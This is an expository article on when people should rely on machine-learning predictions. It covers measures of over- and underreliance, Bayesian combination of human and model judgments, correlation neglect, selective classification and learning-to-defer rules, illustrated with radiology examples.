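# When workers trust a machine-learning model's predictions, and what happens when the model defers to them

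## What it means to rely on a prediction

Radiologists, judges, child-protection workers and content moderators increasingly see a machine-learning model's output when they decide a case. This output is called a prediction. Research on human–AI decision-making studies when people follow predictions, when they overrule them, and whether seeing the predictions makes their decisions better or worse.

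Suppose a radiologist sees a small dense patch on a mammogram and judges it harmless. A model gives the same image a score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hospital's threshold for the label "cancer" is 0.5 or higher, so the radiologist now has to resolve a disagreement with the model. If the threshold were 0.8, the label would be "no cancer" and she would move on to the next image.

How seriously the radiologist should take the 0.7 depends on whether the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match frequencies. If it is, about 70% of the images with a score of 0.7 show cancer. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so about 30 in every 100 women with that score still do not have cancer, and the radiologist may have evidence that this patient is one of them, such as an older image on which the patch looks the same. It would help her to know whether the model responded to the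 patch or to a scar elsewhere in the image. If the model is opaque, she cannot find out, because its users cannot see or follow how it reaches a prediction. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* describes this opacity as a barrier to relying on such systems appropriately.

### Three ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, the model advises on every case and a person makes every decision. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) calls that person a human-in-the-loop, a decision-maker who can override the model's recommendation.

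A hospital can also let the model decide the cases it predicts with high confidence and pass the rest to a radiologist. This is called selective prediction, and passing a case on is called deferral. If the model decides every image with a score below 0.05 or above 0.95, and 60 images in 100 fall in those bands, its coverage is 60% and the other 40 images form the deferred set. Instead of fixing the bands, engineers can train the deferral rule on data about the errors of both the model and the person, which is called learning to defer. Whatever the rule, the radiologist sees only the deferred images, which are not an ordinary mix, and she may know that the model deferred them. She might take the deferral as a hint that something is wrong with the patient, or she might read more carefully because she has fewer images to read. It is therefore an open question whether people decide deferred cases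 as they would without a model.

In the remaining arrangement, the person decides whether to consult the model. The radiologist reads the image and looks at the model's score only when she is in doubt, so she never consults it when she is confident but wrong. Deferral has a similar weakness, because the model never passes her an image when it assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction.

### Trust and reliance

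A person relies on a prediction when she follows it in her decision. Reliance is behaviour, so an observer can check whether it happened, while trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition of trust by the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See. They define it as the attitude that an agent will help somebody reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable.

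Trust and reliance can occur separately. Schemmer and colleagues describe a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. The same customer could also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a radiologist with forty images left at the end of a shift may well follow a model she distrusts.

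A questionnaire cannot replace a record of decisions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares two interfaces for industrial decision support, measures "intended reliance", the participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks. That is much closer to trust than to reliance as defined here.

### Right and wrong predictions, followed and rejected

Overreliance is following a wrong prediction. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a system's diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Underreliance is rejecting a correct prediction. Appropriate reliance is following correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones, case by case.

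In a hypothetical example, a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly. Two radiologists, A and B, each label all 100 images and can see the model's label for each one.

| | Model right (80 images) | Model wrong (20 images) |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist follows** | Appropriate reliance: A 76, B 69 | Overreliance: A 4, B 11 |
| **Radiologist rejects** | Underreliance: A 4, B 11 | Appropriate reliance: A 16, B 9 |

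Both radiologists agree with the model on 80 images, but A gets 76 + 16 = 92 images right and B gets 69 + 9 = 78. Each total is the sum of the two "appropriate" cells because, with only two labels, rejecting a wrong prediction means choosing the right label. Measuring only how often each radiologist agrees with the model would miss the difference in accuracy.

The gap could be wider still. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the range of accuracy that a given amount of agreement allows, and for a model that is right on 80% of cases and a person who follows 80% of its predictions the range runs from 60% to 100%. They also work out what happens when the person cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones. If *p* is the model's accuracy and *a* the share of predictions the person follows, the expected accuracy of the final decisions is

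*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*).

With both at 0.8, this comes to 68%. When *p* is above one half, the expression never exceeds *p*, so a person who can't tell when the model is wrong can expect to match its accuracy only by never overriding it.

Hospitals that keep a radiologist alongside a model usually hope for complementary performance, in which person and model together do better than either does alone. Suppose A and B would each get 76 images right unaided. A's 92 then beats both her own 76 and the model's 80. B gets 78 with the model's help, which is two more than B would get unaided but two fewer than the model gets alone. Complementary performance also requires following the model on a minimum number of images. Somebody who follows this model on only 60 images can get at most 60 + 20 = 80 right, the same as the model alone.

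Accuracy counts all errors equally, but in medicine some errors matter more than others. The false negative rate is the share of positive cases that are called negative, which here means the share of cancers a reader misses. Suppose 10 of the 100 images show cancer. A makes 8 errors, so her accuracy is 92% whether they are all false alarms or all missed cancers. Her false negative rate is zero in the first case and 80% in the second.

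Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. It is one possible cause of overreliance, but it cannot be identified from the table. B may have followed some of the 11 wrong labels after carefully re-examining an ambiguous image, and others without looking.

### How experiments measure reliance

The table also does not show what A and B would have decided without the model. When A follows a correct label, the model may have changed her mind or confirmed what she already thought. Experimenters therefore often borrow a procedure from older research on human advice, in which the participant gives a first answer, sees the prediction, and then gives a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the framework behind it, called judge-advisor, in which a "judge" hears an "advisor" and then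 decides. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer already matches the prediction, so Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where the two differ.

Suppose two radiologists, A and B, give the same first answers on 100 images. They agree with the model on 64 images, where the shared answer is right 60 times and wrong 4 times, and they keep those answers. They disagree with the model on the other 36, where the model is right on 20 and the radiologists are right on 16. Each radiologist switches to the model's answer on 16 of these 36 images. All of A's switches correct a mistake, while 9 of B's correct a mistake and 7 replace a right answer with a wrong one.

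| Measure | What it counts | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the model, out of all cases | 80% | 80% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the model's answer, out of all disagreements | 44% | 44% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches, out of disagreements where the model is right | 80% | 45% |
| Relative self-reliance | First answers kept, out of disagreements where the model is wrong | 100% | 56% |

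Only the last two measures, which come from Schemmer and colleagues, separate A from B. When participants answer with a number, researchers often use the weight of advice instead, which is how far the person moved toward the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. A radiologist who first puts the chance of cancer at 20%, sees the model's prediction of 70% and settles on 45% has moved 25 of the 50 points, a weight of 0.5.

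Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance itself. It judges a person by how each case turned out. In their view this runs together two difficulties, knowing how often the model is right and deciding well on the information at hand. A radiologist who has nothing to go on except a calibrated 0.7 is sensible to follow it, yet the definition would call her overreliant in 30 cases out of 100. It also gives a near toss-up the same importance as a case in which the model was obviously the worse guide. They propose to define reliance as a probability,

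γ = Pr(final answer = model's answer | model's answer ≠ person's first answer),

and to compare it with the γ of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and chooses between them as well as that information allows.

The gap between a real person and this ideal has two parts. If we generously assume that the images contain enough information for the ideal decision-maker to settle all 36 disagreements correctly, she switches on 20 of them and makes 96 correct decisions, missing only the 4 images that the person and the model both get wrong. If she could switch only 16 times, as A and B did, she would make at most 92 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues call this difference of 4 images reliance loss, which comes from switching too rarely or too often. A and B both switched too rarely, and this is A's only loss. B makes 78 correct decisions, and the further 14 images she loses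 are discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of the most that combining person and model could add, here 96 − 80 = 16 images.) Urging B to follow the model more often would address the 4 images but might do nothing about the 14.

All of these measures require people to answer before they see the model's prediction. Many workplaces never collect that first answer, and people who give one may anchor on it, so Schoeffer and colleagues study the concurrent set-up, in which the prediction is visible from the start. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how to estimate reliance in this set-up by adding a control group that works without the model. If 40% of the control group disagree with the model on an image, but only 30% of the people who saw its label do, then seeing the label reduced disagreement by a quarter. This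 estimate applies to groups and can't be used to identify which individuals changed their minds. Other experiments add steps. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals the prediction and its explanation at separate stages to distinguish their effects.

Experiments measure reliance in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what participants did. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 8 underreliance and 8 the switch fraction. In 20 experiments, participants gave a first answer before seeing the prediction, and in four they saw the prediction from the start. Some experiments used both procedures. Ten counted only whether the final answer matched the prediction, which Raees and Papangelis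 call the traditional view. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues and counted only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the prediction.

Radiologist B's overreliance varies so much with the definition that a reader who saw the figures in separate papers would probably think they described different people. On the traditional view, she followed 11 of the model's 20 wrong labels, or 55%. If we leave out the 4 mistakes that she and the model shared from the beginning, she gave in on 7 of 16, or 44%. The overreliance formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those 7 by all 36 disagreements, which gives 19%.

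Some measures do not fit the four cells above. Warren and colleagues, for example, asked participants in a fact-checking experiment to choose between "Use AI Prediction" and "Do more research", and a participant could choose more research without deciding that the prediction was wrong. Most of the 22 reviewed experiments tested lay people or crowd workers, and only two recruited people who knew the domain or worked with AI, so their figures would not apply directly to a hospital even if they all used the same measure.

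All of these measures require a prediction that a person can follow or reject. A deferred case may not have one, in which case agreement and switching can't be measured. Researchers can still compare the person's decision with the one that the same person, or a similar one, makes on the same image when no model has sorted the images. The comparison must include only the deferred images. If the 40 deferred images are harder than the rest, a radiologist's accuracy on them will be lower than her accuracy on all 100, even if the model's presence has not affected her.

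## Theory: how much weight a prediction deserves

Nobody can say that a radiologist follows a model too often without some idea of how often she ought to follow it. Decision theorists approach this by describing an ideal worker, who knows how reliable she and the model are and combines the two by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its odds form the rule is a multiplication:

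odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose half the images in a pile show cancer, so the prior odds are even. The radiologist labels 70% correctly and the model 80%, whether or not there is cancer. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Her label then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 and the model's has 0.8/0.2 = 4. If both labels are "cancer", the odds of cancer are 4 × 2.33 ≈ 9.33 to 1, a probability of about 90%. If the model's label is "cancer" and hers is "no cancer", the odds are 4 to 2.33, a probability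 of about 63%.

So the ideal radiologist sides with the model in every disagreement, and she gets 80% of the labels right, the same as the model alone. Her opinion never changes a label, but it does show which labels are more likely to be wrong. She and the model agree on 62 images in 100, where they are right 90% of the time, and disagree on the other 38. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can improve just by always following a more accurate model, which leaves it unclear why a person should be involved at all, ethical and legal reasons aside.

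She can do better than the model if the strength of her evidence varies and she knows when it is strong. Suppose her 70% accuracy comes from reading half the images, the clear ones, with 90% accuracy and guessing on the other half. On the clear images, her odds of being right are 9 to 1, compared with the model's 4 to 1, so she keeps her own answer. She follows the model on the rest. Her accuracy is then 90% on one half and 80% on the other, or 85% overall.

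The weight a prediction deserves can also depend on which answer the radiologist gives. If she catches 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm on 20% of healthy images, her likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for "cancer" and 0.1/0.8 = 1/8 for "no cancer". With even prior odds and independent evidence, she should abandon a "no cancer" reading only if the model's calibrated probability of cancer exceeds 0.89, but she should abandon a "cancer" reading if it falls below 0.18. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, develop algorithms for combining a model's probabilities with the judgment of a person who gives only a label.

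### When the evidence overlaps

The calculations so far assumed independent errors. Suppose instead that the model already uses everything the radiologist sees, and uses it better. Her reading is then a poorer summary of the same evidence. Once she knows the model's answer, her own adds no information (its likelihood ratio is 1), and the model's answer is 80% likely to be right whether she agrees with it or not. The shared evidence also makes the two agree more often, which may feel reassuring even though it is not further evidence that the model is right. For her to be right 70% of the time, they must give the same label on about 83 images in 100, up from 62 with independent errors.

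Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a model each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, because healthy people far outnumber the sick. Two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the model reads the same test results as the doctor and repeats her flag, the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistook the second flag for independent evidence and treated these patients would treat about 14 healthy people for every sick one.

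Amin and colleagues then derive when it is best to leave the decision to the person, to the model, or to a person who sees the model's output and neglects the correlation. They assume that the world contains many small clues to an unknown quantity, all equally informative. The person averages the clues she has and the model averages its own. A source's precision, which is the inverse of the variance of its errors, grows in proportion to the number of clues it draws on. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. She knows how precise each source is, but she combines them as if they had no clues in common. Her expected squared error is

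1/*T* + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>/*T*², where *T* = τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>.

Here τ<sub>0</sub> is the precision of what everybody knew beforehand, τ<sub>H</sub> is the person's precision and τ<sub>A</sub> is the model's. If the two sources were independent, her error would be 1/*T*, so the other term is the error added by the overlap. Her error without the model is 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>), and the model's error without her is 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>). The best arrangement has the smallest of the three errors. With τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> both set to 1, the thresholds for the model's precision are as follows:

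| Overlap | Person alone is best | Assisted person is best | Model alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1.00 | never | above 1.00 |

When the overlap is less than half, most of what the model adds is new to the person, and she gains from it despite her mistake. A weak model makes her predictions worse than they would be without it once the overlap is more than half. Above 75%, with these settings, the assisted person is never the best choice. But the predicted harm is fairly small. Seeing the model's prediction raises her squared error by at most about 2% at an overlap of 67%, and at most about 7% at 85%.

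The last column exists only because of correlation neglect, because a worker who allowed for the overlap would never do worse than the model alone, however precise the model became. A better model that draws more clues from the same pool does not remove the problem, because it will still share about the same proportion of them with the person. The overlap changes if the model gets a new kind of data or if the person starts attending to different things. The derivation assumes a numerical estimate with normally distributed errors, so a hospital could not use these thresholds directly. Even where those assumptions do not hold, a model's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it will help somebody.

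### Why opacity makes the weight uncertain

The ideal worker has to know which of her evidence the model has used, but she can't find out if the model is opaque. Suppose a calibrated model gives an image a 0.8 probability of cancer, or odds of 4 to 1. The radiologist sees a patch on the image that looks the same on an older one, and she knows that unchanged patches are eight times as common in women without cancer as in women with it. If the model did not use the older image, and its evidence is otherwise independent of hers, the odds fall to 4/8 and the probability of cancer to 33%. If the model did use it, the probability is still 80%.

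The clue model gives a rough estimate of how much this ignorance adds to a person's error. Suppose she and the model are equally precise, and she already knows half of the model's clues. Her expected squared error is 0.50 alone and 0.44 if she uses the model's output with correlation neglect. If she knows that half the clues overlap but not which half, she can lower it to 0.43. If she knows exactly which clues the model used, she can subtract the ones she already knew from its average and lower her error to 0.40.

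A worker may also be unsure how good the model is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a rational decision-maker who knows how good her own judgement is and how closely the model's output resembles it, but not how closely that output tracks the truth. They consider this situation common, since a model's predictions are easy to collect while the true outcomes may be hard to observe. She wants to use the model in a way that leaves her no worse off on average than ignoring it, for any model quality she considers possible.

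Such a rule exists if she is confident that the model has at least some positive relation to the truth and that its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. She works out what she could have predicted of the model's output from her own judgement, and moves a cautious distance in the direction of the remainder. If the errors are positively correlated, the rule exists only when

γ < δ*n*,

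where γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that she thinks possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the model's output and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variance in her own judgements that is noise. The more their errors coincide, the better the model must be, or the worse the worker. This is bad news for experts, who have a small *n*. When Byun and Wilder compared people with large language models on forecasting and social-science benchmarks, they found positively correlated errors. Instructing the language model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

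Calibration does not tell a worker how much weight to give a model's score against her own judgment. Suppose a model gives 100 images a score of 0.7, and 70 of them show cancer. The radiologist calls 30 of the 100 harmless. She should overrule the model on all 30 if they are exactly the images without cancer, and on none if they all show cancer. The model is equally well calibrated in both cases. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a general version of this point in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Any fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a label will, in some situations, be less accurate than the worse of the two parties, unless it essentially always follows the same party. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to following the more confident party.

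The theorem allows one exception: following a calibrated party is always safe when it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but not when it gives 0.95. The theorem does not show how often the bad situations occur in practice. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires either independent predictions or data on how the two parties behave together. A worker who is shown a model's score usually has neither.

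### Conditions for complementary performance

If the combined answer on each kind of case is no better than the better party's and no worse than the worse one's, the combination can beat both the person and the model overall only if the person is better on some kinds of case and the model on others. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) illustrates this with two equally common kinds of case and an average loss, a measure of error, of 0.75 for the person and 0.50 for the model.

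In one scenario, the person's losses on the two kinds of case are 1 and 0.5, and the model's are 0.35 and 0.65. If the person gives most weight to her own view where she is weak and to the model where it is weak, their combined loss is 0.79, worse than either alone. More sensible weights reduce it to 0.53. In another scenario, the averages and the sensible weights stay the same, but the person's losses are 1.15 and 0.35 and the model's are 0.2 and 0.8. The combined loss is then 0.45, lower than either alone. But on the cases where the person was strong, her loss rises from 0.35 to 0.46, so patients of that kind would have been better off if she had never seen the model.

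Differences in error also determine whether a model makes a better partner than a second person would. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. A Bayesian model then combined the answers and confidence of two classifiers (people or networks) at a time and estimated how strongly the two were correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks.

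Combining two equally able classifiers with correlation ρ multiplies their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones by √(2/(1 + ρ)). The gain is about 8% for two people with a correlation of 0.7, and about 20% for a person and a network with a correlation of 0.4. At these correlations, the formula for unequal pairs implies that a network with less than roughly four-fifths of the person's ability is a worse partner than a second, equally able person.

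Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" for a mixed pair that beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines. For a hospital deciding whether to keep a radiologist alongside its model, it matters more whether the mixed pair beats either party alone. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. They asked neuroscientists and three language models to pick the genuine version of a study's abstract from two candidates, and combined the answers by logistic regression. The people were less accurate than the models, yet adding a person improved every team of one or more models. When the calculation left out confidence ratings, the teams with a person no longer reliably won. Leaving confidence out did no harm in the photograph task, so calibrated confidence may matter more in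 some tasks than in others. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the most accurate language models because a person can add little to a model that is rarely wrong.

In both studies a formula combined the human and machine judgments, so no participant had to decide what to do with a prediction. The results show that people had information the machines lacked, but not that they would have used it well. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of such information as the best result attainable with both parties' decisions minus the best attainable with one party's alone. By this measure, the radiologist who is right 70% of the time on every image adds nothing to the model's labels, while the one who reads half the images with 90% accuracy and knows which half adds 5 percentage points. In the paper's crowdsourced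 experiment, people improved more over their unaided performance when the model had more information that their own decisions lacked.

### The errors to expect

A real worker can get any part of the ideal worker's calculation wrong. If the radiologist who is right 70% of the time believes she is right 90% of the time, she compares odds of 9 for her own answer with odds of 4 for the model's, keeps her answer in all 38 disagreements, and ends with 70% accuracy when she could have had 80%. If she judges herself correctly but thinks the model is right only 60% of the time, she compares 2.33 with 1.5 and makes the same decisions. Someone who sees only her decisions therefore cannot tell whether she overrates her own evidence or underrates the model's. The two mistakes need different remedies, because telling her the model's true accuracy would correct the second but would not help if she already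 knows it and overestimates herself.

She may also give the model about the same weight on every image, even though the right weight depends on what she knows. She would then rely on the model too much when her own insight is worth more, and too little when it is worth less. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, describes this pattern in people's use of algorithms and cites Balakrishnan and colleagues for it.

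Double counting causes harm when the worker and the model agree, because it makes her overconfident. If she believes an answer is 90% likely to be right when the true figure is 80%, she may skip a further test that she would otherwise have ordered. Amin and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists made mistakes when combining a model's evidence with their own.

Something similar may have happened in a quiz tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran for *AI, Take the Wheel*. Teams of experienced players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates and then gave a final answer. Overall, they rarely missed a correct suggestion. But when the team's first answer was wrong and one AI teammate gave the same wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%. The AI systems' reported confidence was little help, because when people and AI disagreed, it was close to chance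 as a guide to the right answer.

Gor and colleagues attribute the missed answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Correlation neglect, which means treating related sources as if they were independent, would have the same effect. Sound reasoning might too, since two independent and equally reliable sources should outweigh one. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how much the team's errors overlapped with those of the teammate that agreed with it.

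## Theory: when a model should pass a case to a person

A radiologist who sees a prediction on every image may misjudge the model or count the same evidence twice. Deferral removes the need to weigh predictions, because either she or the model decides each image. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) recommend deferral in *Who Should Predict?* as a way to avoid overreliance. But a hospital that uses deferral needs a rule for which images go to the radiologist.

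### Chow's rule

The standard starting point is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970: abstain when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of abstaining. Suppose that an error costs 1, that abstaining costs *c*, and that a calibrated model gives an image a probability *p* of cancer. The label "cancer" is wrong with probability 1 − *p* and the label "no cancer" with probability *p*. The better of the two labels therefore has an expected cost of min(*p*, 1 − *p*), and abstaining is cheaper when

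*c* < min(*p*, 1 − *p*), which is the same as *c* < *p* < 1 − *c*.

The model should decide only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. A hospital that lets the model decide only images with scores below 0.05 or above 0.95 is acting as if *c* were 0.05, meaning that one error is as bad as 20 reviews. If *c* is one half or more, the model should never abstain, because even a coin toss has an expected loss of only one half.

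The two kinds of error can have different losses. If the loss is 10 for a missed cancer, 1 for a false alarm and still 0.05 for a review, the label "no cancer" has an expected loss of 10*p*, which is lower than the loss for a review only when *p* is below 0.005. The upper limit stays at 0.95. The radiologist now also receives every image with a score between 0.005 and 0.05, which could be a lot of extra work in a screening programme where most women are healthy.

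The cost *c* has to include errors made after the model abstains. If the radiologist misreads 4% of the images she receives, and her time adds 0.01 per image, then *c* is 0.05. Using one value of *c* for every image assumes that she is equally likely to misread any of them.

### Coverage, selective risk and the confidence threshold

It is often hard to say what an error costs in units of review time. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver, and ask how anyone would set the costs. They work with two measurable quantities instead. Let *g*(*x*) be 1 if the model decides case *x* and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ be 1 if its prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

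coverage φ = E[*g*(*x*)] and selective risk *R* = E[ℓ · *g*(*x*)] / φ,

where E stands for the average over all cases. Selective risk is the model's error rate on the cases it keeps, so a model that gets 3 of its 60 kept images wrong has a selective risk of 5%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method starts with an already trained neural network. The network's last layer produces a positive number for each possible label, and these numbers add up to 1. The method uses the largest number as a measure of confidence, and the network decides a case only when this number reaches a threshold. The number does not have to be a calibrated probability, as long as higher values go with fewer errors.

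The user chooses a target risk and an acceptable chance of missing it. An algorithm then sorts a sample of labelled cases by confidence and searches for the threshold that keeps the most cases while guaranteeing the target. The guarantee comes from counting errors among the kept cases. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 of them, its true error rate is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Because the algorithm tries several thresholds, it divides the acceptable chance of missing the target among them.

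Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their network was correct on 93.5% of the photographs when it labelled all of them. With a target risk of 1%, it labelled 79% of the test photographs and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it labelled 96%.

A hospital may prefer to choose its coverage based on staffing. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two options, maximising coverage at a fixed risk or minimising risk at a fixed coverage. If radiologists have time for only 40 images in every 100, the hospital needs a coverage of 60% and has to accept the resulting selective risk.

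A higher threshold usually lowers the selective risk, but not always. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which accuracy on the kept cases never falls as the threshold rises: wherever the threshold is placed, the model is no more accurate on average on the cases just below it than on those above it. The condition can fail when the world changes after training. In a test on film ratings split by date, Doku measured confidence by the amount of past data, and the condition failed as often as when the system abstained at random. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee can also fail after such a change, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled sample.

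Selective risk also leaves out the cases that the model passes to a person. A hospital could truthfully report a selective risk of 1% even if its radiologists misread a third of the deferred images.

### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) took the person's errors into account when deciding whether a model should pass on a case, and called this learning to defer. They imagine a model that detects melanoma but is inaccurate on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain prediction.

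The quantity to minimise is the average loss of the whole system. For case *i*, let *y* be the true label, *m* the model's label and *h* the person's label. Let *r* be 1 if the model defers and 0 if it decides, and let *c* be the cost of a review. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Over *n* cases, the loss is

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ { (1 − *r*<sub>i</sub>) · 1[*m*<sub>i</sub> ≠ *y*<sub>i</sub>] + *r*<sub>i</sub> · (1[*h*<sub>i</sub> ≠ *y*<sub>i</sub>] + *c*<sub>i</sub>) }.

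A kept case adds 1 to the sum if the model is wrong. A deferred case adds the cost of the review, plus 1 if the person is wrong.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule that minimises this loss when reviews are free, and a review cost is easy to add. Let *e*<sub>M</sub>(*x*) be the probability that the model is wrong on a case that looks like *x*, and *e*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) the probability that the person is. Keeping the case has an expected cost of *e*<sub>M</sub>(*x*), and deferring it has an expected cost of *e*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) + *c*(*x*). Each case has its own term in the sum, and the choice made on one case does not change the terms for the others. The total is therefore smallest when every case goes to whichever party is cheaper:

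defer *x* when *e*<sub>M</sub>(*x*) > *e*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) + *c*(*x*).

If the model has a 20% chance of being wrong about an image and the radiologist has a 30% chance, the model should keep the image despite its low confidence. It should defer another image, despite high confidence, if its own chance of error is 4%, the radiologist's is 1% and the penalty for a review is 0.01. Chow's rule is the special case in which the radiologist's chance of error plus the review penalty, *e*<sub>H</sub> + *c*, is the same for every image.

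The radiologist may have evidence that the model lacks, such as an older image. The deferral rule can't use that evidence, so *e*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) is her average error rate over all cases with the same model input *x*.

To estimate the two error rates, engineers need a true label and a person's label for every training case, which makes the data expensive. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the true label from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the person's label from a radiologist outside that group.

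Deferral can fail if engineers train the model first and only then use such data to estimate how often the person errs on each kind of case and compare that with the model's error rate. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which a population has two groups and the expert is always right about the larger one. A simple model trained for the best average accuracy across both groups may fit neither. It would do better to specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert, but it can learn this only if engineers train the model and the deferral rule together.

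Mozannar and colleagues point out that a jointly trained model may become very inaccurate on the cases it defers, because the loss does not penalise its errors there. If a hospital still displayed the model's prediction on a deferred image, the radiologist could be looking at advice from a model that never learned to classify such images.

### Why training needs a surrogate loss

Engineers train a neural network by changing its parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The loss *L* counts mistakes, and a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves every label and deferral the same, so engineers cannot tell from *L* which direction to take. They therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that changes slightly with each small step and is lowest at a good deferral rule.

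Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label in their surrogate. The network gives each label a score, and training raises the score of the true label and, on cases that the person got right, the score of "defer" as well. They prove that the surrogate is consistent, which means that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises it will follow the best rule.

A less flexible model has no such guarantee. Mozannar and colleagues study linear rules, which separate cases with a straight boundary. Suppose some pair of linear rules, one for labelling and one for deferring, would make no errors. They prove that even then, no fast algorithm can always find a pair that does much better than a coin toss, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. They propose an exact search for small problems and a new surrogate for larger ones. On an artificial dataset where the lowest possible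 error rate was 7.5%, the exact search had an error rate of 11.2%, the new surrogate 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%.

### The fixed-human assumption

Suppose a hospital gives 10,000 images to a model with a coverage of 90%. The model correctly labels 97% of the images it keeps. Radiologists labeled the same images before the hospital had a model, and they were right on 90% of the 1,000 deferred images. The hospital therefore expects the team to be right on 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 90% = 96.3% of all images. If the radiologists now label only 80% of the deferred images correctly, the team's accuracy is 95.3%.

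| | Errors on 9,000 kept images | Errors on 1,000 deferred images | All errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists as accurate as their old labels (90%) | 270 | 100 | 370 | 96.3% |
| Radiologists less accurate in practice (80%) | 270 | 200 | 470 | 95.3% |
| No deferral, model right on 85% of the 1,000 | 270 | 150 | 420 | 95.8% |

The difference of one percentage point means 470 errors instead of 370, which is 27% more. The last row adds the assumption that the model would have labelled 85% of the deferred images correctly. Judged by the old labels, deferral prevents 50 errors, but in practice it adds 50, so the hospital would have had fewer errors if it had let the model decide everything.

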